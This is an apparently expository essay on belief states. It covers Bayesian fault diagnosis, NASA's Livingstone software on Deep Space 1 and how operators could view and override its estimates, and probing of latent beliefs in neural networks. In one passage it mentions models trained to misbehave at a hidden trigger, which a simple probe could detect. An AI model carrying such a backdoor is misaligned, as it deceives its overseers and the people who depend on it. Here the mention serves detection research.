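# Explicit belief states in spacecraft diagnosis and latent beliefs in learned systems

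## What a belief state is and what an operator needs from one

A belief state is a system's estimate of conditions it cannot observe directly, based on its past actions and observations. The idea developed in control theory and operations research. In 1965, Karl Johan Åström described the general problem of controlling a process with incomplete information. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998), Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra applied techniques from operations research to this problem in artificial intelligence.

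Spacecraft need such estimates because their valves, switches and sensors can fail, nobody can inspect them in flight, and a sensor that reports a fault may itself be faulty. Livingstone, a NASA diagnosis program that flew on two spacecraft between 1999 and 2005, kept its estimate in terms that engineers had chosen, and ground staff could display it. Neural networks that steer robots, play games or answer questions also work from partial information. They carry information about what they don't observe in their activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output, but nobody labelled those numbers. People who rely on such a network would like at least as good a view of its estimate as Livingstone's operators had, and a way to correct it.

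The hidden state is the full condition of whatever the system has to deal with, including anything the instruments don't reveal. An observation is what the instruments return, such as a current, a temperature or a camera image. It depends on the hidden state but is rarely enough to identify it. For a spacecraft, engineers can describe the hidden state as a list of modes, one per component, where a mode is a named condition such as on, off, stuck closed or unknown failure. An exact belief state gives every possible hidden state a probability, and the probabilities add up to one.

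### Updating a belief: a heater that seems to draw no current

Each new action and observation changes the belief. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, give the standard rule, an application of Bayes' theorem. In slightly different notation it reads:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The rule is easiest to follow from right to left. The term b(s) is the old probability that the hidden state was s. The action just taken is a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that it turns state s into state s′. Σₛ adds up all the ways of arriving in s′, one for each state the world might have been in before. This sum is the predicted probability of s′ before any instrument reading. P(o | s′) is the chance of getting the observation o if s′ is the true state. Multiplying by it shifts probability toward the states that made the observation more likely. The sign ∝ means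 "proportional to", so the products still need rescaling to add up to one. The result, b′(s′), is the new probability of s′.

Suppose ground staff command a heater switch on, and a sensor measures the current through the heater. Everything worked until now, so the old belief assigns probability 1 to one state and the sum has a single term. The known failure rates then give a predicted probability of 0.989 that all is well, 0.008 that the switch is stuck off, and 0.003 that the sensor has failed and reads zero regardless of the current. (A double failure is rare enough to leave out.) The sensor reads zero. That is impossible if all is well and certain under either fault, so the three products are 0, 0.008 and 0.003. Dividing each by their total, 0.011, gives about 73% for the stuck switch and 27% for the failed sensor.

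A little later, a thermometer near the heater shows a rise. Nobody has sent a command in between, and the chance of a new failure so soon is negligible, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. If the switch is stuck, a rise has probability 0.05, since something else would have to warm the spot. If only the sensor has failed, the heater is running and a rise has probability 0.95. The new products are 0.727 × 0.05 = 0.036 and 0.273 × 0.95 = 0.259, which rescale to about 12% for the stuck switch and 88% for the failed sensor.

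| Hidden state | Belief after the command | Chance of a zero reading | Belief after the zero reading | Chance of a temperature rise | Belief after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All well | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | not needed | 0 |
| Switch stuck off | 0.008 | 1 | 0.727 | 0.05 | 0.123 |
| Sensor failed, reads zero | 0.003 | 1 | 0.273 | 0.95 | 0.877 |

An operator would respond to a stuck switch by using a backup heater, and to a failed sensor by ignoring its readings. An operator who sees only the leading explanation after the zero reading would probably use the backup, but one who sees 73% against 27% has a reason to wait for the thermometer.

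The arithmetic can also give the wrong answer if the list of states is incomplete. If the engineers had left the failed sensor out of their model, the zero reading would have made the stuck switch certain, and the temperature rise could not have changed that, because a state missing from the list can never gain probability. A catch-all mode such as "unknown failure" is partly a defence against this.

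The rule needs only the previous belief, the latest action and the latest observation. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a controller that chooses its actions from the belief state can do as well as one that remembers the full history. But fifty components with four modes each have about 10³⁰ joint states, so practical diagnosis software has to approximate the belief state. The first approximation to examine is Livingstone's.

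### Explicit and latent beliefs

In the heater example, the belief is explicit because it is stored in variables whose meaning the designers fixed in advance. Anyone who wants to know about the switch can look up its entry. This requires a model of the world with its states and probabilities written down, and nobody has such a model for a camera-guided robot or a chatbot. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the usual substitute is a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers from step to step as a compressed history. Training adjusts the network until those numbers help with its task. If the numbers contain information about the state of the world that guides what the network does, that information is a latent belief.

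*Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration that such numbers can resemble a proper belief state. In the simplest experiment, an agent wandered at random through a square room on a grid and saw only a five-by-five window around itself. A recurrent network learned to tell real future observations from decoys. The researchers then froze the network and trained a separate classifier to predict the agent's true position and orientation from the network's internal numbers. Early in one episode, the classifier spread its prediction over many positions. At step 32 the top wall came into view and the prediction narrowed to three neighbouring possibilities, then to one about 20 steps later. So the network had encoded uncertainty as well as location. However, the agent moved at random, so its actions did not depend on the estimate.

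A learned belief can be explicit. Toro Icarte and colleagues had software search for a small state machine to serve as an agent's memory, using a set of detectable events that people supplied. In their example, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms. A good machine for this task has four states with plain meanings: there is no cookie, there is a cookie in an unknown room, the cookie is in the green room, and the cookie is in the blue room.

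### Reading activations with a probe

The classifier that Guo and colleagues trained is a probe, a small separate model that predicts a chosen fact from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes the standard form, the linear probe, which computes g(Wh + b). Here h is the list of activations at some layer, W and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on examples it wasn't fitted to, the fact is predictable from the activations.

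A probe can score well by learning the answer itself. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, a flexible probe may identify the word from the activations and memorise that "dog" is a noun, even if the network has computed nothing about grammar. To guard against this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real task and identical wherever the word occurs. The network cannot have computed these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

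A linear probe on ELMo, a language model, reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on real parts of speech by a tenth of a point.

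*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to control tasks that give each word a fixed random tag. Words such as "love" can be nouns or verbs, so a task that allows only one tag per word bears little resemblance to language. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that the method suits facts about single words and that its extension to whole sentences is less clear. This matters for belief states because a fact about the world is seldom a fact about one word. Researchers can still adapt the method by designing control labels to account for whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that could have scored well just by detecting an activation's position in a model's written reasoning. It shuffled labels among activations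 from the same position, so that position could not explain a probe's advantage over its control. All 50 of the main probes still beat their controls.

A control task cannot show whether a network uses the information a probe recovers from it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a matching network trained on sentences that varied in tense and 50% for guessing. Much of this information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, since accuracy was only about 61% when a similar network started with random vectors.

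Larger models show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, and split the model's activations into thousands of component features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped that answer between "True" and "False" in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6% of answers, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the rates were 12.2% for features that mattered to both and 8.5% for probe-only features, so used and unused features are less distinct than the first results suggest.

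To learn whether a network relies on what a probe finds, researchers must change the activations and see whether behaviour changes as it should. Even then, Barez and colleagues warn, unchanged behaviour proves little, because the network may hold the same information in a second place. They also caution against taking a probe's failure as proof that the information is absent. For some purposes, a correlation is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a simple probe that almost perfectly separated triggered from ordinary inputs in models trained to misbehave at a hidden trigger. Someone who only wants an alarm may not need to know how the misbehaviour comes about.

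### Four questions for an operator

Someone who has to depend on a belief state needs to know whether people can read it, check the reading, and correct it, and whether the system acts on it.

An operator reads the heater belief by looking at the 73% and 27% next to the names of two faults. Reading a network's belief requires a probe, or some other decoder, for the fact in question. Checking a belief requires a source other than the reading itself. For the heater, that source was the thermometer. For a network, it may be a simulator that records the true state, an exact calculation of what the belief should be, or a control task. Whether the system acts on the belief depends on the components downstream, so a spacecraft can display a careful diagnosis that no controller uses. A network can also act on information that no probe has located.

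Correction is the most demanding requirement. An engineer may know from ground tests that a certain current sensor is unreliable and want the belief state to reflect that. Overwriting a number is easy, but the change also has to persist through the next update, reach everything that depends on it, and leave the rest of the belief state unchanged.

### When the word "belief" is fair

Calling Livingstone's estimate a belief state is uncontroversial because the term has a technical definition in spacecraft diagnosis. Calling a pattern in a language model's activations a belief is more contentious. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria, which a representation can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

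Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly right where the model ought to know the answer. Accuracy alone is a weak test, because other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, coincide with truth on any practical set of test sentences. In earlier work Herrmann and Levinstein took a probe that scored over 80% on common facts and added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

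Coherence means that a model's beliefs fit together. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve the negation, and rewording a sentence should not change the belief. Coherence is also insufficient alone, since a pattern that tracks "most Westerners believe it" can be about as coherent as one that tracks "it is true". Uniformity means that one way of decoding beliefs works across subjects, from city locations to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity, in that the pattern that marks truth can differ between positively and negatively worded statements about the same cities.

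Use means that the model draws on the representation, in the role a belief would play, when it produces its output. Their example is a model asked what to take out in the rain. If an intervention pushes "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend something worse than an umbrella. It is fairly easy to specify how a changed belief should affect the output in a board game, but much harder for truth in general, because what a model should say also depends on what it is trying to do.

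An explicit belief state like the heater's is coherent and uniform because of how it is built. Its accuracy depends on the engineers' model, and its use depends on what they connected to it. None of these four criteria requires that people be able to correct the belief, so a representation could meet them all and still leave an operator with no safe way to change it.

Some critics reject any talk of belief in language models. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model does not really know anything because, fundamentally, it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth because doing so helps them reproduce. This reply leaves open whether any given model tracks the truth.

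On a more relaxed view, talk of belief is a convenient description, justified by the predictions it allows. Interpretationists in philosophy go further and hold that being predictable as a rational believer is all there is to having beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the predictive part. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three fields, including kidney disease screening, and asked 16 differently framed questions about each case. They then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. For the most capable models, that number, inferred from some of the answers, ranked the rest correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models were much less consistent. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe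 anything. Because they inferred the number from answers alone, it can help an operator predict what a model will do, but it does not identify anything inside the model that the operator could change.

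## How Livingstone estimated hardware modes

Livingstone grew out of a challenge in 1995, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave a group of artificial intelligence researchers five months to show that software could run a spacecraft without help from the ground. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) illustrates the need for such software with the Cassini probe, which had to enter orbit around Saturn while the planet blocked its radio link to Earth. The researchers built Remote Agent, which combined three programs. A planner chose and scheduled tasks, an executive broke the tasks down into commands, and Livingstone worked out the hardware's condition and how to recover from faults.

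*A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes the two halves of Livingstone's design. Mode identification inferred each component's mode from commands and sensor readings. Mode reconfiguration looked for commands that would restore any function the spacecraft had lost. Both used the same model of the hardware.

### Components as state machines

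Engineers described each type of component as a finite state machine, which is a list of modes and the possible transitions between them. A component makes one transition at every step. When it works properly, it makes the nominal transition for the command it has received. Failure transitions lead to failure modes, and each failure transition has a probability. A mode can also have constraints, which hold while the component is in that mode. For example, the flow into and out of a closed valve is zero.

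Williams and Nayak's worked example is a valve driver, the electronic unit that relays "open" and "close" commands to a valve. It has three variables: its mode, the command coming in (cmdin) and the command going out to the valve (cmdout). One of its constraints reads

mode = on ⇒ (cmdin = open ⇒ cmdout = open)

which means that a driver that is on passes along an "open" command. One of its nominal transitions reads

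(mode = on or mode = off) and cmdin = off ⇒ next mode = off

The published model amounts to the following.

| Mode | What the driver sends to the valve | Next mode if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|
| On | "Open" or "close" when it receives that command, otherwise nothing | Off after "off"; on after "on" or "reset" |
| Off | Nothing | Off after "off"; on after "on" or "reset" |
| Resettable | No constraint | On after "reset"; otherwise still resettable |
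| Failed | No constraint | Failed |

The model also has one failure transition, which can take the driver from any mode to "failed". The two fault modes don't constrain the output, so a driver in either is consistent with any behaviour. Muscettola and colleagues describe a variant in which a driver can move from "on" to the resettable fault and sometimes return without a command, which is how an engineer would model an intermittent fault.

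Engineers modeled a whole spacecraft by connecting component models through shared variables. For example, the driver's outgoing command is the valve's incoming command, so if a valve fails to open, it may be stuck or its driver may not have passed on the command. The model updates all components at the same time, and several can fail in the same step.

### Coarse readings and unknown failures

Before sensor data reached Livingstone, separate software called monitors sorted each reading into a range, such as low, nominal or high, or reported a symptom, such as an attitude error in a certain direction. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a switch that has just received an "off" command. The current sensor returns 0.3 amps, a monitor turns this into "current is non-zero", mode identification infers that the switch is still on, and mode reconfiguration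 suggests sending the command again.

Muscettola and colleagues report that in modelling Deep Space 1, the first spacecraft to fly Livingstone, these coarse descriptions in terms of deviations from nominal were more than adequate for diagnosis and recovery. They were replying to Elisha Sacks and Jon Doyle, who had written that qualitative equations are "far too general for practical use". Engineers could write the models while the hardware was still changing, because many design changes don't affect a coarse model. If the designers substitute a valve that gives more thrust, the value of "nominal thrust" changes but the model stays the same. These models suit diagnosis because the direction of an error is often enough to identify which part has failed. Bernard and colleagues note that the models can identify a failed thruster from the signs of the errors in the spacecraft's orientation but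 cannot predict how well the spacecraft would fly without it.

The models included an unknown-failure mode to cover faults missing from the list of modes. Bernard and colleagues explain that any behaviour that fits none of a component's known modes is consistent with this one. Livingstone could therefore conclude that a component had failed even if its engineers had not foreseen the failure, or had left it out because no recovery was possible. Because the mode fits any behaviour, it needs a low probability to keep it from being diagnosed too often to be useful. In tests on digital circuits, Williams and Nayak set the probability of the known faults at 0.099 and of an unknown fault at 0.002.

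### From prediction to conflict

Mode identification starts from the states that were possible a moment ago and the commands just sent. In slightly simplified notation, Williams and Nayak define the new set of possible states as

S′ = ( ⋃τ τ(S, μ) ) ∩ Σ ∩ O

Here S is the old set of possible states and μ is the commands. A transition τ specifies whether each component of the spacecraft works normally or fails in some particular way, and τ(S, μ) is the set of states it can lead to. ⋃ combines the results of all such transitions. Σ is the set of states that the constraints allow, O is the set of states that match the sensor readings, and ∩ keeps only the states that belong to every set. Like the exact update, this predicts first and then uses the observation, but it only sorts states into possible and impossible.

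Computing the whole set would be infeasible for a real spacecraft, so Livingstone searched for its most likely members. It checked transitions of the whole spacecraft in order of prior probability (their probability before the latest readings) and kept the first few consistent with those readings. Each of these is a candidate, which assigns a mode to every component.

Ground staff command the heater's switch on, and the current sensor reads zero. As before, the switch sticks off with probability 0.008, and the sensor fails and reads zero with probability 0.003. Suppose the model also contains a camera switch, which is unrelated to the heater and fails with probability 0.009. If the three fail independently, the prior probability of each candidate is the product of the probabilities for its parts.

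| Candidate | Prior probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.9801 | Tested and rejected |
| Only the camera switch fails | 0.0089 | Ruled out without a test |
| Only the heater switch sticks | 0.0079 | Tested and kept |
| Only the sensor fails | 0.0029 | Tested and kept |
| Heater switch and camera switch fail | 0.00007 | Search stops here |
| Sensor and camera switch fail | 0.00003 | Not reached |
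| Heater switch and sensor fail | 0.00002 | Not reached |
| All three fail | 0.0000002 | Not reached |

The search begins with the candidate in which everything works. A working heater switch turns on when it receives an "on" command, and current flows, so a working sensor should read more than zero. But the sensor reads zero, so this candidate is impossible. The program records which assumptions each deduction uses. The contradiction depends on two assumptions, that the heater switch works and that the sensor works. Together they form a conflict, a partial assignment that no consistent candidate can contain.

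The program then generates new candidates that differ from the rejected one in a single component, and drops any that still contain the conflict. The second candidate in the table, a failed camera switch, still has the heater switch and the sensor both working, so the program drops it without testing it, even though it is more likely than either real explanation. In a model with 80 components, the same conflict would rule out every candidate in which the heater switch and the sensor both work, whatever combination of the other 78 components has failed.

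The program next tests the stuck switch and the failed sensor, in order of probability, and both fit the zero reading. The candidate after them, in which the heater switch and the camera switch both fail, is about 110 times less likely than the most likely one. In their circuit tests, Williams and Nayak ended the search when the next candidate was 100 times less likely than the best one, or when they had ten candidates. Under that rule, this search ends after testing three of the eight candidates and keeping two. Those two form an ambiguity group, a set of rival candidates that the readings cannot separate.

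The table leaves out the unknown-failure modes, which would add more low-probability candidates. These modes matter when no other candidate fits the observations. If the sensor had reported an unusually high current, neither listed fault would explain it, since one stops the current and the other makes the sensor read zero. The search would then continue down the list until it reached a candidate in which some component had failed in an unknown way.

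### Newmaap: a simulated arrival at Saturn

For the 1995 challenge, the JPL engineers defined Newmaap, a simulated, scaled-down version of the Cassini spacecraft, and gave it Cassini's hardest task, entering orbit around Saturn even if any single part failed. Livingstone's model of Newmaap had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 10⁴³ combinations of modes. In logical form, the model had 3,424 propositions (true-or-false statements such as "this valve is open") and 11,101 clauses (rules that connect the propositions). Williams and Nayak report results for seven failure scenarios, which they label but do not describe.

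| Scenario | Seconds to diagnose | Candidates checked | Candidates kept | Seconds to find a recovery | Recoveries checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGA preaim | 2.2 | 7 | 2 | 1.7 | 4 |
| BPLVD | 2.7 | 5 | 2 | 2.9 | 8 |
| IRU | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| EGA burn | 2.2 | 7 | 2 | 3.6 | 11 |
| ACC | 2.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.9 | 5 |
| ME hot | 2.4 | 6 | 2 | 3.8 | 13 |
| Acc low | 5.5 | 16 | 3 | 6.1 | 20 |

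The search never checked more than 16 candidates, and diagnosis took at most 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time. Some researchers had argued that logical deduction was too slow for a system that has to react quickly, and Muscettola and colleagues present Livingstone as a counterexample. The circuit tests also support this view. On the largest circuit, with 3,512 components, the search checked 71 candidates in 61.5 seconds. The circuit that took longest to diagnose had 1,669 components, and the search checked 140 candidates in 113.3 seconds. The number of candidates depends much less on system size than one might expect, although each check takes longer in a bigger model.

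Livingstone never narrowed a Newmaap failure down to one candidate. Williams and Nayak attribute this to the small number of sensors, which they say is typical of spacecraft because every extra sensor adds weight. Their table doesn't show whether the true fault ranked first among the candidates kept. The full prototype, with planner and executive, provides better but indirect evidence. It got the simulated spacecraft into orbit within its one-hour window despite half a dozen or more failures, including unplanned bugs in the simulator. The diagnoses were therefore good enough for recovery, but not necessarily correct, since the same recovery can work for more than one fault.

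### Where the estimate fell short of an exact belief state

Kurien and Nayak (2000), in *Back to the Future for Consistency-based Trajectory Tracking*, note that a fuller spacecraft model has 150 or more components with an average of four modes each. That gives at least 2³⁰⁰ states, far too many to list with a probability for each. Livingstone carried forward only a small number of states, extending each one by the transitions that were most likely given the latest readings alone. This is usually reasonable, because components usually respond correctly to commands, and when one breaks, the next readings often show it.

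Keeping only the likeliest states fails when a fault stays hidden for a while. Kurien and Nayak describe a pump, two valves and the driver that controls both valves. Suppose, for simplicity, that the software tracks a single state. The driver receives a command to switch on but has failed. No sensor reveals this, so the software keeps the likelier state, in which the driver is on, and discards the true one. When the valves are then commanded to open, the software assumes they are open. After the pump starts, a sensor shows pressure at its outlet, but no fluid flows past the valves.

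By now the software can no longer reach the right explanation. The pressure reading rules out the pump, and a driver that failed only now would not close valves that were already open. The only explanation left is that both valves shut by themselves at the same moment, and the software has to accept it however improbable it is. The same would happen with any number of valves. If the model has no transition for a valve closing by itself, no candidate remains. Tracking more states makes this rarer but doesn't prevent it, because whatever fraction of the possibilities the software tracks, someone can construct a case in which the truth lies outside it. Livingstone 2, which flew on the Earth Observing One satellite from 2004, kept a history so that it could revise such assumptions.

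A second shortcut affects how Livingstone weighed evidence. Williams and Nayak start from Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a transition τ after the observation O is

p(τ | O) ∝ p(O | τ) p(τ)

The probability p(O | τ) is 0 if the transition τ rules out the observation O, and 1 if τ guarantees O. Often the transition only allows the observation, so the right value is somewhere in between. Williams and Nayak say that estimating this value is difficult and needs more research. Their search ranks candidates by p(τ) alone and uses the observation only to test consistency, which in effect sets p(O | τ) to 1 for every candidate that passes.

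In the exact calculation for the heater, the temperature rise cut the probability of a stuck switch from 73% to 12%. Livingstone's models could not express that a reading was unlikely but possible. If the engineers had written a rule that the temperature never rises when the heater is unpowered, the reading would have ruled out a stuck switch. Without that rule, the reading would have been consistent with both faults and given no reason to prefer the failed sensor. The shortcut favors the unknown-failure mode most, because that mode allows every reading and is never penalized for predicting none. Its low prior probability has to offset this advantage.

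Livingstone also ranked individual histories, whereas the exact rule adds up the probabilities of all histories that lead to the same state. Suppose two histories, each with probability 0.003, end with a closed valve, and a single history with probability 0.005 ends with an open one. Under the exact rule, the closed valve is more probable, by 0.006 to 0.005, but a ranking of single histories puts the open valve first.

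This matters less when the probabilities are far apart, and Kurien and Nayak argue that in machines they usually are. Failures are one or more orders of magnitude less likely than normal behaviour, so the combined probability of a few unlikely histories seldom matches that of a likely one. Engineers rarely know a component's exact failure rate, particularly on a one-off spacecraft in a new environment, but they can say fairly easily which failures are more plausible than others. Kurien and Nayak conclude from their experience with Livingstone that probabilities correct to an order of magnitude are enough. This is a good argument for rough numbers when one explanation is far more likely than the others, but it helps less with a choice like 73% against 27%.

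### Why people could read the estimate and software could use it

Despite these approximations, the estimate was easy to read without a probe. Engineers had named every variable and every value it could take, so a diagnosis looked something like "heater switch: stuck off". People could also inspect the reasoning behind a diagnosis. An engineer who doubted that a driver in the off mode sends nothing to its valve could look up that rule and compare it with the hardware documentation. Muscettola and colleagues expected this to help spacecraft engineers certify the software, since they could examine the models without being experts in the search algorithm. However, a readable rule can still be wrong, and the diagnosis it produces then looks as clear as a correct one.

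Remote Agent's other programs acted on the same variables. Mode identification reported changes of mode to the executive, which could then work with statements about hardware and ignore the underlying sensor values. Bernard and colleagues describe a task that needed a switch to stay on. The executive placed a lock on the property "switch on" in its database. If mode identification later inferred that the switch was off, the database changed, which violated the lock, and the executive interrupted the tasks that depended on the switch being on. It then tried to turn the switch back on, either by its own methods or by requesting a recovery from mode reconfiguration. If that failed, it put the spacecraft into a safe waiting state and requested a new plan from the planner that didn't use the switch, so a changed diagnosis could alter what the spacecraft did for days afterwards.

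The 1996 design handled ambiguity by limiting recovery to commands that would achieve the goal from every state that mode identification still listed as possible. Among these, the software chose the one with the lowest penalty. With the heater, sending "on" again would do nothing if the switch was stuck, so the software would turn on a backup heater, which would warm the spot under either explanation. It could not choose to wait for the thermometer, as an operator might, because it evaluated only commands that would reach the goal in the next step.

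Some recoveries also needed information from outside the diagnosis. On Deep Space 1, the mechanism that pointed the engine and the one that turned the solar panels shared an electronics board. Resetting the board could clear a communication fault in one mechanism, but it also interrupted control of the other. Even a correct list of modes doesn't include what the spacecraft is currently doing, so the executive had to specify which functions mode reconfiguration should preserve.

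Livingstone's set of modes had gaps, many of them deliberate. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a stuck switch. Its driver may have failed, or too much current may have welded it shut. If both causes produce the same sensor readings and call for the same recovery, the model needs only one mode, "stuck". This keeps models small and is reasonable for recovery software, but an engineer who wants to know why switches keep failing would need other information.

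Because the monitors gave only coarse readings, Livingstone also missed gradual changes. A current could rise for weeks within the nominal range without changing the monitors' output, so the rise could not affect the diagnosis until the current crossed a threshold. Livingstone also used transition probabilities that did not depend on the current state, so a valve that had opened and closed ten thousand times had the same modeled chance of sticking as a new one.

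## Deep Space 1, 1999: what ground staff could see and change

Livingstone first flew in May 1999. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 for 29 hours from 17 May and for another six hours on 21 May. The spacecraft was about 126 million kilometres from Earth, and Rayman (1999) gives the round-trip time for a radio signal as 14 minutes in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*. Any estimate that ground staff saw was therefore at least seven minutes old, and a correction would take another seven minutes to reach the spacecraft.

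The flight model covered only the hardware that the experiment needed. Bernard and colleagues list 57 components, including these 39:

| Component | Number | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| Ion engine | 1 | Standby, startup, steady thrusting, shutdown, beam out, controller hung, unknown |
| Power switch | 12 | On, off, tripped on, tripped off, stuck on, stuck off, unknown |
| Switch position sensor | 12 | Nominal, stuck on, stuck off, unknown |
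| Current sensor | 3 | Nominal, unknown |
| Thruster valve | 8 | Nominal, stuck closed, unknown |
| Power bus | 3 | Nominal |

The team gave the power buses no failure mode in the model because it considered a bus failure too deadly and too unlikely to include. If a bus had failed, Livingstone would have had to attribute the problem to a switch, a sensor or another component that had a failure mode. The model did include some switches that Remote Agent never commanded, which allowed Livingstone to request an end to the experiment if the power system entered a state the team had not planned for.

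### How the estimate reached the ground

Remote Agent's telemetry averaged 10 bits per second, when the whole spacecraft could send about 4,000, according to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. That was enough for both the component modes and progress reports from the planner and the executive, because a list of modes is compact. Based on the number of modes each component had, specifying a mode for each of the 57 components takes about 100 bits, or ten seconds of telemetry. After that, most messages reported only changes.

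The telemetry contained only the independent variables of Livingstone's model, since the others follow from them. For example, the mode of a working valve driver and its incoming command determine its output, so a spacecraft would not need to transmit the output. A second copy of Livingstone on the ground inferred the rest of the state from the telemetry. The operators therefore saw a reconstruction, which worked because the same model ran on the spacecraft and on the ground.

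Two copies of a program also need the same inputs to produce the same output. The team kept a ground copy of the planner too. On the first day, the planner in flight had to undo far more of its choices than in a ground test the day before, under conditions the team believed were identical. This caused some alarm until staff found that the spacecraft and the testbed had different files of target asteroids. Bernard and colleagues report no such mismatch between the two copies of Livingstone.

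A program called Stanley displayed the reconstructed state as a diagram of the spacecraft's components. Blue meant working and powered off, green working and powered on, yellow a recoverable failure, purple a degraded component, and red a permanent failure. When Livingstone diagnosed a fault, an alert box appeared, and clicking on the entry opened the diagram at the failed part and its surroundings. Clicking on a component showed a history of all its changes of state. Stanley did not show continuous quantities such as the charge in a battery.

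The colours also left out uncertainty. In one fault in the flight scenarios, a thruster valve stuck closed. Livingstone could infer from the resulting error in the spacecraft's orientation that one of two valves had stuck, but not which one. This didn't prevent a recovery, because switching to a different method of attitude control would work in either case. The text telemetry could express some doubt, and Bernard and colleagues give the example of a valve changing from nominal to "possibly-stuck-closed". However, none of Stanley's five colours meant "possibly", and Bernard and colleagues mention no display of probabilities. An operator could have seen which part Livingstone had flagged, but not how likely the fault was.

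Most messages reported only changes, so a lost packet could leave the ground staff's information out of date. The program PacketView listed packets as they arrived and marked any gaps in their numbering. ExecView, which displayed progress through the plan, could not handle gaps and sometimes showed the plan's state incorrectly during the flight. Bernard and colleagues describe no similar trouble with Stanley, although the ground copy of Livingstone depended on the same stream of packets.

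### Commands for changing a diagnosis

The first prototype of Remote Agent could not accept corrections from the ground, because it was designed for a situation in which nobody could help. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, describe what the team added once it started working with spacecraft operators. The main addition for Livingstone was a message called MI_HEALTH_UPDATE, which named a device and gave its status, such as "healthy" or "failed". Operators could send it at any time, with any status the model defined for that device. It was also the only way to bring back a device that Remote Agent had declared failed. Even if engineers repaired the device with their own commands, the software would keep treating it as broken until someone sent the update.

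If operators declared a device failed while it was in use, Livingstone would treat this like a fault it had detected itself and notify the executive, which would start the usual recovery. If they declared a failed device healthy, nothing would happen until the planner started its next plan. To use the device sooner, operators had to force a new plan, which meant abandoning the current one and putting the spacecraft into standby.

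A mistaken correction would not last. If the device was still broken, Remote Agent would try to use it, repeat the same diagnosis and declare it failed again. Pell and colleagues expected this to waste time and resources but to have no dire consequences. It is a sensible protection against operator error, but it probably limited valid corrections too. If an operator overruled a diagnosis because they knew the model misinterpreted a certain reading, the same reading would presumably lead Livingstone back to the same mistake. A lasting correction would require changing the model, and Pell and colleagues write that operators could update only some of Remote Agent's models without a full software upgrade. The message also had no field for a probability, so operators could declare a sensor failed but could not mark it as less reliable.

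With a second message, EXEC_POLICY_UPDATE, operators could tell the executive that a device was usable or unusable. The planner would then avoid an unusable device, even if Livingstone had diagnosed it as healthy. Operators could therefore restrict the use of a device without putting a false diagnosis into the estimate. Pell and colleagues give the example of a data recorder that shows signs of wear, which operators might want to keep out of routine plans and save for an important observation.

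Pell and colleagues describe the full design, and caution that Deep Space 1 carried only a subset of it.

### Whether anyone changed the estimate in flight

Deep Space 1's managers required formal objectives for each of the 12 new technologies on board. Livingstone had three, and one of them was to "demonstrate ability to update MIR state via ground commands". (MIR, for mode identification and recovery, was the team's name for Livingstone's role in Remote Agent.)

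The original six-day scenario tested this. Remote Agent would try to turn off the camera and find its power switch stuck on. After several recovery attempts, the planner would write a new plan that left the camera on. While that plan ran, the team would end the fault, and ground staff would tell Livingstone that the switch was working again.

The team simulated all the faults in the experiment by feeding Remote Agent false monitor readings, so the switch would have been working even though "stuck on" was the right conclusion from the evidence. Livingstone could not have detected this from its readings, but the ground staff knew it in advance, which made the scenario a good test of an operator's ability to overrule the software.

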